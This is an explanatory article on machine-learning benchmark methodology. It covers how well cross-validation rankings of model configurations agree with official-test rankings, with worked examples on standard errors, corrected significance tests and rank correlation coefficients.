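# Do Cross-Validation Rankings Predict Official-Test Rankings? Measuring Agreement and the Stability of Benchmark Winners

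## Two rankings of the same models

In machine learning, a benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and a fixed score that researchers use to compare ways of building predictive models. The task might be to read a digit from an image, or to judge from an interview whether a person is depressed. Each case in the dataset has a label, which is the right answer for that case. A learning method uses labelled cases to produce a model, the model predicts labels for new cases, and the score measures how well the predictions match the true labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on whether it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark, a norm known as the "iron rule" of the field.

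Many benchmarks produce two rankings of the same configurations. A configuration is a complete specification of a model's inputs, its learning method and that method's settings. The development ranking orders configurations by their scores in cross-validation, which reuses the data that researchers may work with freely. The official-test ranking orders them by their scores on an official test set kept out of that work. The two orders often differ, which is awkward for anyone who chooses a configuration from one of them or reads a first place in a published table.

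### Training, development and test data

A model's score on the cases it learned from is almost useless for predicting how well it will do on new ones. A method that only stored each training case with its label would score perfectly on those cases but could not label any others. So researchers hold some cases back. They usually fit models to the training data, compare configurations and choose settings on the development data, and measure the final model on the test data.

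The development data cannot also serve as the test data. Someone who tries fifty configurations and keeps the one with the best development score has chosen it partly because it happened to suit those particular cases, so that score will overstate how well it performs on new ones. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore recommend reserving the word "test" for data that play no part in building the model.

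Many authors say "validation" for "development", but in competitions "validation" can have another meaning. In *How to judge a competition*, Pavão uses "validation set" for cases whose labels the organisers hide but on which participants can still obtain a score. Only the organisers can obtain a score on his test set. When comparing the two rankings, the important distinction is between the test set and all other cases. The development ranking may use any of those other cases, including the training cases.

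### Cross-validation

In a small dataset a separate development part is expensive, because every case in it is a case lost to training. K-fold cross-validation avoids the loss by letting the cases take turns:

1. Divide the cases at random into K parts of equal size, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside, train the configuration on the other K − 1 folds, and let the resulting model predict the labels in the fold set aside.
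3. Do the same for each of the other folds, training from scratch every time.
4. Average the results over all cases.

The cross-validation estimate for $n$ cases is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error on case $i$ of the one model that did not train on it. Each case is used once for testing and K − 1 times for training. Researchers get a development ranking by computing this estimate for each configuration, preferably with the same folds, and sorting the results.

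The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that five and ten folds are the popular choices, and that cross-validation has a small bias. With 200 cases and five folds, each model trains on 160. Since models generally improve with more data, cross-validation slightly understates what a configuration would achieve with all 200. This can distort a ranking only if some configurations lose noticeably more than others from the smaller training set.

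At the extreme, each fold holds a single case, which is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Medical data usually call for the leave-one-subject-out variant, in which each fold holds all the data from one person. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) show why in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, using an imaginary study in which an algorithm has to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with the disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the researchers leave out one person at a time, the algorithm misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so accuracy is roughly 50%. If each person contributes ten recordings and the researchers leave out one recording at a time, accuracy rises to 100%. Nine recordings of the same person remain in the training data and nobody else walks at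 exactly that speed, so the algorithm can recognise the person without learning anything reliable about the disease.

The effect also appears in real data, as reported in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 voice recordings of 42 patients. When they split the recordings at random, the model accounted for about 10% of the variation in severity (an R² of 0.105). When they kept each patient's recordings together, R² fell to −0.037, slightly worse than guessing the average severity for everyone.

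Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation keeps all of a person's recordings in the same fold. Ordinary folds can do this too, if each person is assigned to only one fold. Baygin and colleagues stress that the unit to hold out depends on what will be new when the model is used, because a new recording from a known patient is a much easier target than a new patient. Holding out the wrong unit can distort the ranking as well as the scores. When one person's recordings are spread across folds, cross-validation favours configurations that are good at recognising people, an ability that doesn't help on an official test with new people.

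### The official split

Most benchmarks come with an official split, a division into training and test data that their makers drew once and everyone then uses. E-DAIC, a collection of clinical interviews labelled for depression, is split into 163 training, 56 development and 56 test participants. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) pools the training and development participants for cross-validation when it compares the rankings of 96 configurations. Official splits were in use by around 1990, when TIMIT, a speech dataset that grew out of a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, had a training and a test part. The programme's manager wanted a measure of progress that could be trusted by funders, who had grown tired of promises about artificial intelligence.

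Studies share a single test set partly because labelled cases are expensive, but mainly because it makes their results comparable, even though a fresh set for each study would be statistically cleaner. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes an experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did markedly worse on the new images, by about as much as the field had improved in five years, because the images came from a slightly different distribution. If each laboratory collected its own test set, differences of this size would hide the differences between models. With one fixed set, a newcomer can compare a score with the published ones without retraining anybody else's model.

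In the same experiment, scores fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes from this and similar results that rankings, rather than scores, are the main thing benchmarks offer the rest of science. Those results come from image collections with thousands of test cases, and they may not carry over to a test of 56 people.

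A fixed split can also be a poor one. Researchers built MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, from older data in which the training digits came from employees of the American Census Bureau and the test digits came from high school students. They mixed the two sources before drawing a new split. If they had kept the old split, cross-validation would have ranked models on the employees' handwriting, while the official test would have ranked them on the students' handwriting.

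Competitions often split the test set again, into a public part that feeds a leaderboard during the contest and a private part that stays hidden until the end. The Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, held back about three million ratings, used half for the running leaderboard and decided the winner on the other half. On Kaggle, the largest competition platform, participants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which cases belong to which part. The relative sizes of the parts vary. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) list one contest with 696 cases in each part and another, on CIFAR-10 images, with 300 public and 9,700 private cases.

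Contests differ in whether the final ranking includes test cases on which participants have already received feedback. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes a final ranking that uses only the private part of the test set. In a contest on the platform DrivenData, the final score covered the entire test set, including the cases already used for feedback, according to a reply in DrivenData's *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*. PhysioNet, which runs yearly contests on medical data, allows up to 15 entries on a subset of the test data and then, as a rule, a single attempt on the full set. PhysioNet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that repeated testing amounts to "an outer training loop", because people use the scores to adjust their models to the test cases, even if they never see a label.

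### Trained models and learning methods

A row in a ranking can stand for a trained model, which is a finished function that turns an input into a prediction, or for the configuration that produced the model. A configuration produces a different model when it is trained on different patients, and often even when it is retrained on the same patients, because training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights. A number called the random seed controls these choices.

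Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give both objects a precise definition. They work with losses; in terms of scores it comes to this. Let $D$ be a training set of fixed size, $\xi$ the random seed and $g = F(D, \xi)$ the model that configuration $F$ produces from them. The quality of the trained model is its expected score on a fresh case,

$$S(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[s(g(X), Y)\big],$$

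where $s$ scores one prediction against the true label. The quality of the configuration is the average of that quantity over all the training sets and seeds it might have met:

$$Q(F) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\xi}\big[S(F(D,\xi))\big].$$

Automatic tuning counts as part of $F$ as long as it uses nothing outside $D$, so evaluating a configuration that searches for its own settings includes evaluating the search. A hospital about to install a particular model should care about $S(g)$, whereas a researcher who says that one method is better than another is making a claim about $Q(F)$.

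Cross-validation scores a configuration by training K separate models and averaging their results. The final model is trained separately, on all the development data, and the average can be a weak guide to its error. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to those data. A good estimate is evidence that the method suits the problem, but it gives no information about whether this particular fit is better than most. There is no such theorem for other methods, though earlier authors had noticed the same weak connection in practice.

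An official test usually scores one model, trained once on the development data. Some studies reduce the role of luck by averaging the predictions of several models, as Ishikawa and Duke do across five folds and three seeds. Pavão recalls contests where the organisers ran each participant's code several times and kept the worst result, to reward methods whose results vary little.

The two rankings could disagree even with unlimited test and development data. Suppose configuration A beats configuration B by 0.01 on average, but changing the seed moves either score by 0.02. The submitted A model may then be worse than the submitted B model. Both rankings would still be correct, because cross-validation ranks configurations and the official test ranks individual trained models. Public and private leaderboards can't disagree for this reason, because both are computed from the same predictions.

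### Six configurations, two orders

The table shows invented scores for six configurations. Higher is better.

| Configuration | Cross-validation score | Development rank | Test score | Official-test rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1 | 0.74 | 3 |
| B | 0.74 | 2 | 0.77 | 1 |
| C | 0.73 | 3 | 0.76 | 2 |
| D | 0.72 | 4 | 0.73 | 4 |
| E | 0.71 | 5 | 0.69 | 6 |
| F | 0.68 | 6 | 0.70 | 5 |

A drops from first place to third, B and C each move up one, E and F swap places, and D stays where it was. The level of the scores doesn't affect the ranking. Four of the six models scored higher on the test than in cross-validation, but an easier test that added 0.05 to every test score would leave the official-test ranking the same.

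Whether this agreement is good depends on what one wants to know. Judging whether cross-validation is a usable guide to configurations in general means comparing the whole order, which includes all fifteen pairs, weak configurations as well as strong. For someone who needs one good model, E and F matter little, and the question is whether the best models stay the best. Here the result is mixed, since A, B and C fill the top three places in both rankings but the winner changes.

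B ranks first on the official leaderboard, but the two columns of scores don't show whether it would win again on another test set of the same kind. B leads C by 0.01. If the score were plain accuracy on a test of 100 people, that would be a difference of one person. Measuring how secure B's first place is requires more test sets, or a way of imitating them with the existing cases.

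## How noisy each ranking is

On another test set of the same kind, every model in the invented ranking would get a slightly different score, and B could easily lose its narrow lead over C. Cross-validation scores also depend on which cases are in the development data. The more either kind of score varies from sample to sample, the larger the gap between two models must be for that ranking to order them reliably.

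### The standard error of a test score

Suppose a trained model would get a share $p$ of all possible cases right. On a test of $n$ independent cases its accuracy varies around $p$, and the typical size of the deviation is the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The E-DAIC test set has 56 cases, so an accuracy of 75% on it has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 56} \approx 0.058$, or 5.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 64% to 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

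Small test sets are common. Among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, Eve and colleagues found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 cases in total. Setting aside a fifth of 1,000 cases for testing leaves 200, which gives an accuracy near 75% a standard error of about 3 points.

This formula applies to accuracy. Some other scores, such as the area under the ROC curve, are not averages over individual cases, and researchers usually estimate their standard errors with the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the existing cases.

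### Two models on the same cases

The standard errors of two models' scores are a poor measure of how uncertain their ranking is, because both models are tested on the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong affect the two scores equally, so the difference between the scores comes entirely from cases that only one model gets right.

Let $d$ be the share of such cases and $\delta$ the true difference in accuracy. Each case contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, with mean $\delta$ and mean square $d$, so the observed difference has the standard error

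$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With $d = 0.2$ and 56 cases, the standard error of the difference is 6.0 points. It would be 8.2 points for two models with 75% accuracy, each tested on a separate set of 56 people. Pairing helps more when the models are more alike. If they differ on only 5% of cases, the standard error falls to 3.0 points.

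McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the difference between two models is significant. If the models are equally accurate, each case on which they differ is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose A and B differ on 11 of 56 people. A split at least as lopsided as 9 to 2 would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 10 to 1 about 1.2% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, A therefore has to be right on at least ten of the eleven, a lead of at least nine people, or 16 percentage points.

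This standard error applies to two trained models. A claim about the two configurations, $Q(F)$ in the earlier notation, also requires accounting for random variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one trained model of each configuration.

### How large a test has to be

The required test size follows from the standard error of the difference. At the 5% threshold, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of tests (a power of 80%), the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{d/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

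$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

| True gap | Models differ on 10% of cases | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,680 | 23,520 |

With 56 cases and $d = 0.2$, a test would reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more, but neighbours in the official-test ranking of the six invented configurations were 1 to 3 points apart. The normal approximation is rough for so few cases, but the result is close to the 16 points from the coin-toss calculation. The formula also assumes that the researcher picked the two models before seeing the results, and picking the top two from a long list afterwards requires stronger evidence.

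### What more splits cannot remove

Cross-validation tests on every development case, which in E-DAIC means the 219 participants outside the test set. If the predictions for these participants behaved like independent test results, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 2.9 points, half that of the official test. But the models that made the predictions share training data, which adds uncertainty and makes the total uncertainty harder to measure.

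Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, analyse a procedure that divides the same $n$ cases at random into $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test cases, $J$ times over, and averages the $J$ scores. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score from a single split, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores from two splits of the same data. The variance of the average contains $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

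$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

As $J$ grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving $\rho\sigma^2$. The formula requires only that all splits have the same variance and all pairs of splits have the same correlation. According to *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015), both conditions hold for K-fold cross-validation and for random splits.

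The correlation arises because the training sets share most of their cases, random test sets overlap, and a case used for testing in one split is used for training in another. In a single K-fold run, the test folds don't overlap, but the other two sources of correlation remain. If a study happened to recruit unusually easy patients, splitting the data again won't correct for that, because every split draws on the same patients.

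To get a rough idea of the size of $\rho$, suppose a model's error on a case did not depend on which training set it had learned from. Averaging over endless random splits would then be the same as averaging over all $n$ cases once, with variance $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance of a single case's error. One split has variance $v/n_2$, so $\rho$ is the ratio $n_2/n$, the share of cases held out for testing. If 20% are held out and one split has a standard error of 5.8 points, averaging over five splits would reduce it to 3.5 points, twenty to 2.8 and an unlimited number to 2.6.

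### Why the spread across folds is not an error bar

Many papers report the standard deviation of the fold scores to measure uncertainty, or apply a paired t-test to the fold-by-fold differences between two configurations. The t-test divides the average difference by a standard error calculated from the spread of the differences. Both practices treat the folds as independent experiments.

Chance error that affects all splits equally shifts their average score without increasing their spread, so the sample variance $S^2$ of the split scores has an expected value of only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The ordinary t-test uses $S^2/J$ as the variance of the average, which omits $\rho\sigma^2$ and shrinks towards zero as $J$ grows.

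Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that replaces $S^2/J$ by

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2,$$

which is right on average if $\rho$ equals the share of cases held out. For one run of ten folds, the factor in front of $S^2$ rises from 0.10 to 0.21, and the standard error grows by 45%. For ten folds repeated thirty times, which gives 300 scores, the factor rises from 0.003 to 0.114, and the standard error becomes almost six times as large.

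One experiment compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on letter recognition, drawing 300 examples at a time from a collection of 20,000. The nearest-neighbour classifier was deliberately weakened to match the tree's accuracy. The ordinary t-test over repeated splits produced false positives far more often than the allowed 10%, while the corrected test's rate was usually at or slightly below 10%.

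The correction still requires guessing $\rho$, because one cross-validation run provides only an average and a spread, which are not enough to estimate three unknowns: the true difference, the variance and the correlation. Arlot and Celisse's *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every data distribution. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows that the ordinary paired t-test always understates the variance when the folds are positively correlated, and that the correction can overstate it.

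In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (May 2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues examined how often published studies make the mistake. They searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 and found 1,875 studies from 2020 to 2025 that compared models by cross-validation. In 54% of them, it was unclear whether the researchers had tested the difference or reported a confidence interval. Only 210 studies used a test on fold results and described it well enough to assess, and 204 of those (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. This share did not vary detectably with the year, the field, the journal's standing or the sharing of data and code.

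To measure the false positive rate, they created comparisons with no true winner. They made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the labels of the same share of cases independently in each copy, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models differ but have the same expected performance, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference in at most 5% of trials. Across 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, noise level and tuning method, the paired t-test and the similar Wilcoxon test found a difference in about 19% of trials after a single ten-fold run. The rate rose to 77% after thirty repetitions and continued to rise towards 100% with more.

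The variance formula predicts figures of this size. If the scores are normally distributed and the correlation between folds is 0.1, equal to the fraction of data held out in ten-fold cross-validation, the ordinary t-test should give false positives about 15% of the time for one run and 74% for thirty. On any finite dataset, one of two equally good configurations will score slightly better by chance. Repeating cross-validation on the same data measures that chance difference more precisely, so it is more likely to be statistically significant even though there is no difference in the population.

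On a dataset of metabolic pathways, Zeng and colleagues found that running the t-test on individual cases instead of fold averages raised the false-positive rate for one ten-fold run from 24% to 38%. On an official test, however, a paired test over individual cases is valid because each model was trained once and each test case counts once.

Their proposed remedy, a test called SHARP, repeatedly splits the data into two halves and cross-validates within each half. Because the halves share no cases, the difference between their results directly shows how much they vary by chance. Nadeau and Bengio had already used disjoint halves for a second, deliberately cautious variance estimate. SHARP kept false positives near 5% and detected true differences more often than the other valid tests. However, it trains every model on less than half the data, which can change the order of configurations that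 respond differently to more training data. The corrected t-test doesn't require this reduction in training data, but under repeated ten-fold cross-validation its false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios. In a second set of simulations, the rate stayed within bounds.

The 97% refers to tests, and many of the differences tested may still be real. Zeng and colleagues point out that large effects can survive a valid test, and that cross-validation scores remain sound estimates even when their error bars are wrong. A development ranking can therefore be useful even if its published significance tests are invalid.

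### Measuring noise in test cases

More splits still make the scores more stable, even if they can't make them exact. Eve and colleagues measured the improvement and expressed it as a number of test cases. Their sample gain is the factor by which the test set of a single split would have to grow to match the stability of an average over $J$ splits. Let $V_1(m)$ be the variance of the evaluation error for one split with $m$ test cases, and $V_J(n_2)$ the variance for $J$ splits with $n_2$ test cases each. Then

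$$G_J = \frac{1}{n_2}\,\min\{m \ge n_2 : V_1(m) \le V_J(n_2)\}.$$

A gain of 5 means that repeatedly splitting off 100 test cases is as good as having a single test set of 500.

The evaluation error is a model's observed score minus its true score, so measuring it requires far more data than an ordinary benchmark has. The researchers took very large datasets and divided each into three parts:

- The study set plays the role of a small benchmark. They split it at random again and again, each time using 80% for training and 20% for testing.
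- The outer set supplies extra test cases for the model from the first split, which shows how the noise of a single split falls as its test set grows.
- The benchmarking set is large enough to give each model's true score almost exactly. It had 100,000 cases in the simulations, 244,912 images in a task of detecting cancer in tissue samples, and 600,000 reviews in a task of predicting star ratings on Yelp.

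They repeated the whole procedure with 1,000 study sets in the simulations and 50 for each real task.

| Data | Learning method | Gain, 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Simulated | ExtraTrees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Simulated | Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Simulated | Random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Tissue images | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 | |
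| Tissue images | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | |
| Tissue images | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 11.1 | |
| Yelp reviews | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 | |
| Yelp reviews | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | |
| Yelp reviews | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | |

Ridge regression, a simple linear method, behaves almost exactly as the simplification above predicts. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the gain should be $J/(1 + 0.2(J-1))$, which is 2.8 for five splits, 4.2 for twenty and 4.9 for 200, with a ceiling of 5. At the ceiling, cross-validation has averaged over the whole study set once, so more splits add nothing. Methods whose models change more from split to split exceed this ceiling. The random-features method draws new random inputs for each fit, so its models make mistakes on different cases, and averaging cancels some of them.

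The real-data gains are less certain, because each comes from only 50 study sets. Both gains of 11.1 have a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7. A check on the simulated data suggested that intervals from 50 runs contain the right value only about 90% of the time.

Sample gain also leaves out the noise that comes from the study set. A study set that produces poor models lowers a configuration's development score, but this does not count as an evaluation error because the models' true scores are low too. All models in a run learn from much the same data, so they tend to be good or bad together. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between the raw scores of two splits is typically ten to a thousand times the covariance that remains after they subtract the true scores. A gain of 10 therefore doesn't mean that the development score varies ten times less around $Q(F)$. In a ranking, some of this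 noise cancels if unhelpful training data hurt all configurations about equally.

### Retraining on a fixed split

Researchers using an official split often train each configuration several times with different seeds and average the test scores. Eve and colleagues compared this with drawing new splits, using 20 fits for each method and 100 simulated training cases. For ridge regression, which has no randomness to average out, retraining on one fixed split gave a sample gain of 1.0, while new splits gave 3.9. The corresponding gains were 2.1 and 6.7 for the neural network, and 2.3 and 9.3 for random features.

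Averaging results over more training seeds reduces the training noise in an official-test ranking. It doesn't reduce the noise from which people happen to be in a 56-person test set, because every fit is scored on the same people.

### When to stop splitting

Each extra split requires another round of training, so it helps to know early whether more of them will be worthwhile. Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called redundancy, which needs only the study set. Take two splits, find the cases that both held out, and calculate the correlation between the two models' errors on those cases. Average this over all pairs of splits and multiply by the share of cases held out. If the result is $\omega$, the gain should be roughly

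$$G_J \approx \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,\omega}.$$

With 20% held out, an error correlation of 0.9 gives $\omega = 0.18$ and a predicted gain of 4.5 after twenty splits. A correlation of 0.3 gives $\omega = 0.06$ and a gain of 9.3.

Set-ups with higher redundancy after three splits, averaged over many runs, tended to have smaller gains. The rank correlation was −0.81 across 663 simulated set-ups and −0.90 across 36 set-ups with tissue images, where −1 would be an exact reversal. A practitioner has only one run, and single readings were less reliable. In a simulation whose design the researchers had fixed in advance, their rank correlation with the gain after twenty splits was −0.34. High readings were still informative, since no run in the top third reached a gain of 8. Low readings were less informative, since only about a third of the runs in the bottom third reached a gain of 7. The method needs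 a score that is an average over cases, which rules out the area under the ROC curve.

### Different winners from means and single splits

More stable scores led to more reliable rankings in most of the comparisons. On tissue images with 400 training cases, DenseNet121 was truly better than WideResNet101 by 3.6 points. A single split ranked them correctly in 72% of runs, and an average over twenty splits did so in all 50 runs. MobileNetV2 led DenseNet121 by only 0.3 points, and using twenty splits raised the success rate from 46% to 70%. The single-split success rate can fall below 50% because ties counted as failures.

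On the Yelp reviews, which model ranked higher depended on whether the comparison used mean accuracy or single splits. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews at a time. BERT's mean accuracy was about 0.6 points higher, but XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70% to 85% of the single-split comparisons. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored slightly higher, but its training occasionally failed, and the resulting very low scores pulled down its mean. For example, a configuration that scores 0.60 nine times out of ten and 0.30 the tenth time has a mean of 0.57. It would beat a configuration that always scores 0.58 in nine comparisons out of ten, despite its lower mean.

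Averaging over twenty splits put BERT first in 56% of runs, compared with 24% for a single split. Enlarging the single split's test set lowered that figure to at most 18%, because the particular XLM-RoBERTa model being tested is usually better than the BERT model, and a larger test set makes this clearer. An official test that scores one trained model per configuration also compares particular models, so it can rank XLM-RoBERTa first while cross-validation correctly ranks BERT first.

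Ranking the networks correctly is also much easier than showing that their differences are statistically significant. Eve and colleagues knew the true order from their benchmarking sets. On the tissue images, the corrected t-test applied within single cross-validation runs detected the differences far less often than the averages put the networks in the right order. More splits did not help at these sample sizes, because the correction limits how much they can reduce the standard error. With 20% of the cases held out, $n_2/n_1$ is 0.25, so the standard error is $0.67S$ after five splits and $0.55S$ after twenty. Only more cases can reduce it below $0.50S$.

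## Rank correlation across the whole list

A rank correlation coefficient measures how closely two rankings of the same configurations agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are the usual choices. Many papers also report Pearson's coefficient, which uses the scores rather than the ranks.

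### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Let $x_i$ be the cross-validation score of configuration $i$ and $y_i$ its test score, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely the points $(x_i, y_i)$ follow a straight line. If an easier test raises every score by the same amount, $r$ does not change. It depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so it barely changes when two nearly equal configurations swap places, but a single configuration far from the rest can largely determine its value. For the six invented configurations A to F, $r$ is 0.75.

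Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks. If there are no ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of configuration $i$. For A to F the squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.771$.

Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs. With $P$ concordant pairs, which both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders,

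$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Three of the fifteen pairs are discordant (A and B, A and C, E and F), so $\tau = (12-3)/15 = 0.6$. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) point out in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* that $\tau = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both lists. The discordance rate is therefore $(1-\tau)/2$, here 20%. This is often the easiest number to interpret. If someone picks two of these configurations at random and chooses the one that did better in cross-validation, the other will do better on the test one time in five.

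Spearman's coefficient can also be written in terms of pairs. The sum of squared rank differences is always twice the sum, over the discordant pairs, of the distance between the two members in one of the rankings. The three discordant pairs are 1, 2 and 1 places apart in the development ranking, so their distances add up to 4 and the squared rank differences to 8. The distances for all fifteen pairs add up to 35, so $\rho = 1 - 2 \times 4/35$. Kendall's coefficient has the same form, $1 - 2 \times 3/15$, but weights every pair equally.

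This is why Kendall's coefficient is usually the smaller number. Noise mostly reverses configurations that are close together, and Spearman's coefficient gives those pairs little weight. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation $r$, the expected values in a long list are

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r, \qquad \rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}.$$

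Real data can come close to this. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares different automatic judges of the same medical answers. For one pair of judges, Pearson's coefficient is 0.79, Spearman's is 0.79 and Kendall's is 0.60, while the formulas predict 0.78 for Spearman's and 0.58 for Kendall's. For another pair, the values are 0.48, 0.46 and 0.32, and the last two match the predictions to two decimals.

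A threshold for one coefficient therefore can't be used for the other. Under the same normal model, a Spearman coefficient of 0.9 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.72, with 14% of pairs discordant, while a Kendall coefficient of 0.9 means that only 5% are discordant. Search engine researchers conventionally treat two rankings as equivalent if their Kendall coefficient is 0.9 or more, and take a value below 0.8 as a sign of noticeable changes. In *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, Ferro (2017) traces this convention to earlier work by Voorhees. *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) found that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed.

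The rank coefficients all ignore the size of score differences. In *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) criticise the existing ones for ignoring whether the differences are statistically significant, and propose versions that take significance into account. WMT, the yearly machine translation evaluation, had the same problem. According to Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, it replaced Spearman's coefficient with Pearson's in 2014 because many translation systems had almost equal scores and Spearman's harshly penalised any change in their order. Switching to Pearson's made the results vulnerable to outliers.

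### Ties on small tests

Accuracy on 56 people can take only 57 values, so some of the 96 configurations scored that way must tie. If all of them got between 60% and 80% right, only eleven values would be possible (34 to 44 correct answers), and 8% of all pairs would be tied even if the configurations were spread evenly over those values.

Kendall defined two versions of his coefficient for such cases. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain the difference. Tau-a measures an observer's accuracy against a true order without ties, and a tied pair counts as a failure to distinguish two things that do differ. Tau-b measures the agreement of two observers when nobody knows the true order:

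$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}},$$

where $N$ is the number of all pairs and $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Tau-b suits a comparison of a development ranking with an official-test ranking, since both are noisy estimates and neither is the true order.

Suppose B and C had tied on the test. With 11 concordant pairs, 3 discordant and 1 tied, tau-a would be 8/15 = 0.53 and tau-b would be $8/\sqrt{15 \times 14} = 0.55$. The discordance rate would still be 3 in 15, or 20%, but $(1-\tau_b)/2$ would give 22%. When there are ties, it is safer to report the three counts than to estimate the discordance rate from the coefficient.

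Breaking ties arbitrarily, for instance alphabetically, can change the correlation a great deal. In an example by Urbano and Marrero, one of two rankings of six items contains a three-way tie. The six ways of breaking it give Kendall coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6, and their average, 0.4, equals tau-a.

### Distance in positions

Instead of a correlation, some studies report how far configurations move between the two rankings. Spearman's footrule is the sum of the absolute rank differences, $\sum_i |d_i|$, which is 6 for the invented configurations. Dividing by its maximum, which is $n^2/2$ for even $n$ and 18 here, gives a normalised footrule of 0.33.

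A normalised footrule of 0 means the two orders are identical, while unrelated orders average about 2/3, not 1. *Testing Rankings with Cross-Validation* (Sziklai, Baranyi and Héberger, 2021) uses the result that the normalised footrule for two random rankings is approximately normal, with mean 2/3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{8/(45n)}$. For 96 configurations, the standard deviation is 0.043, so a value of 0.5 would be far better than chance and 0.65 would be indistinguishable from chance.

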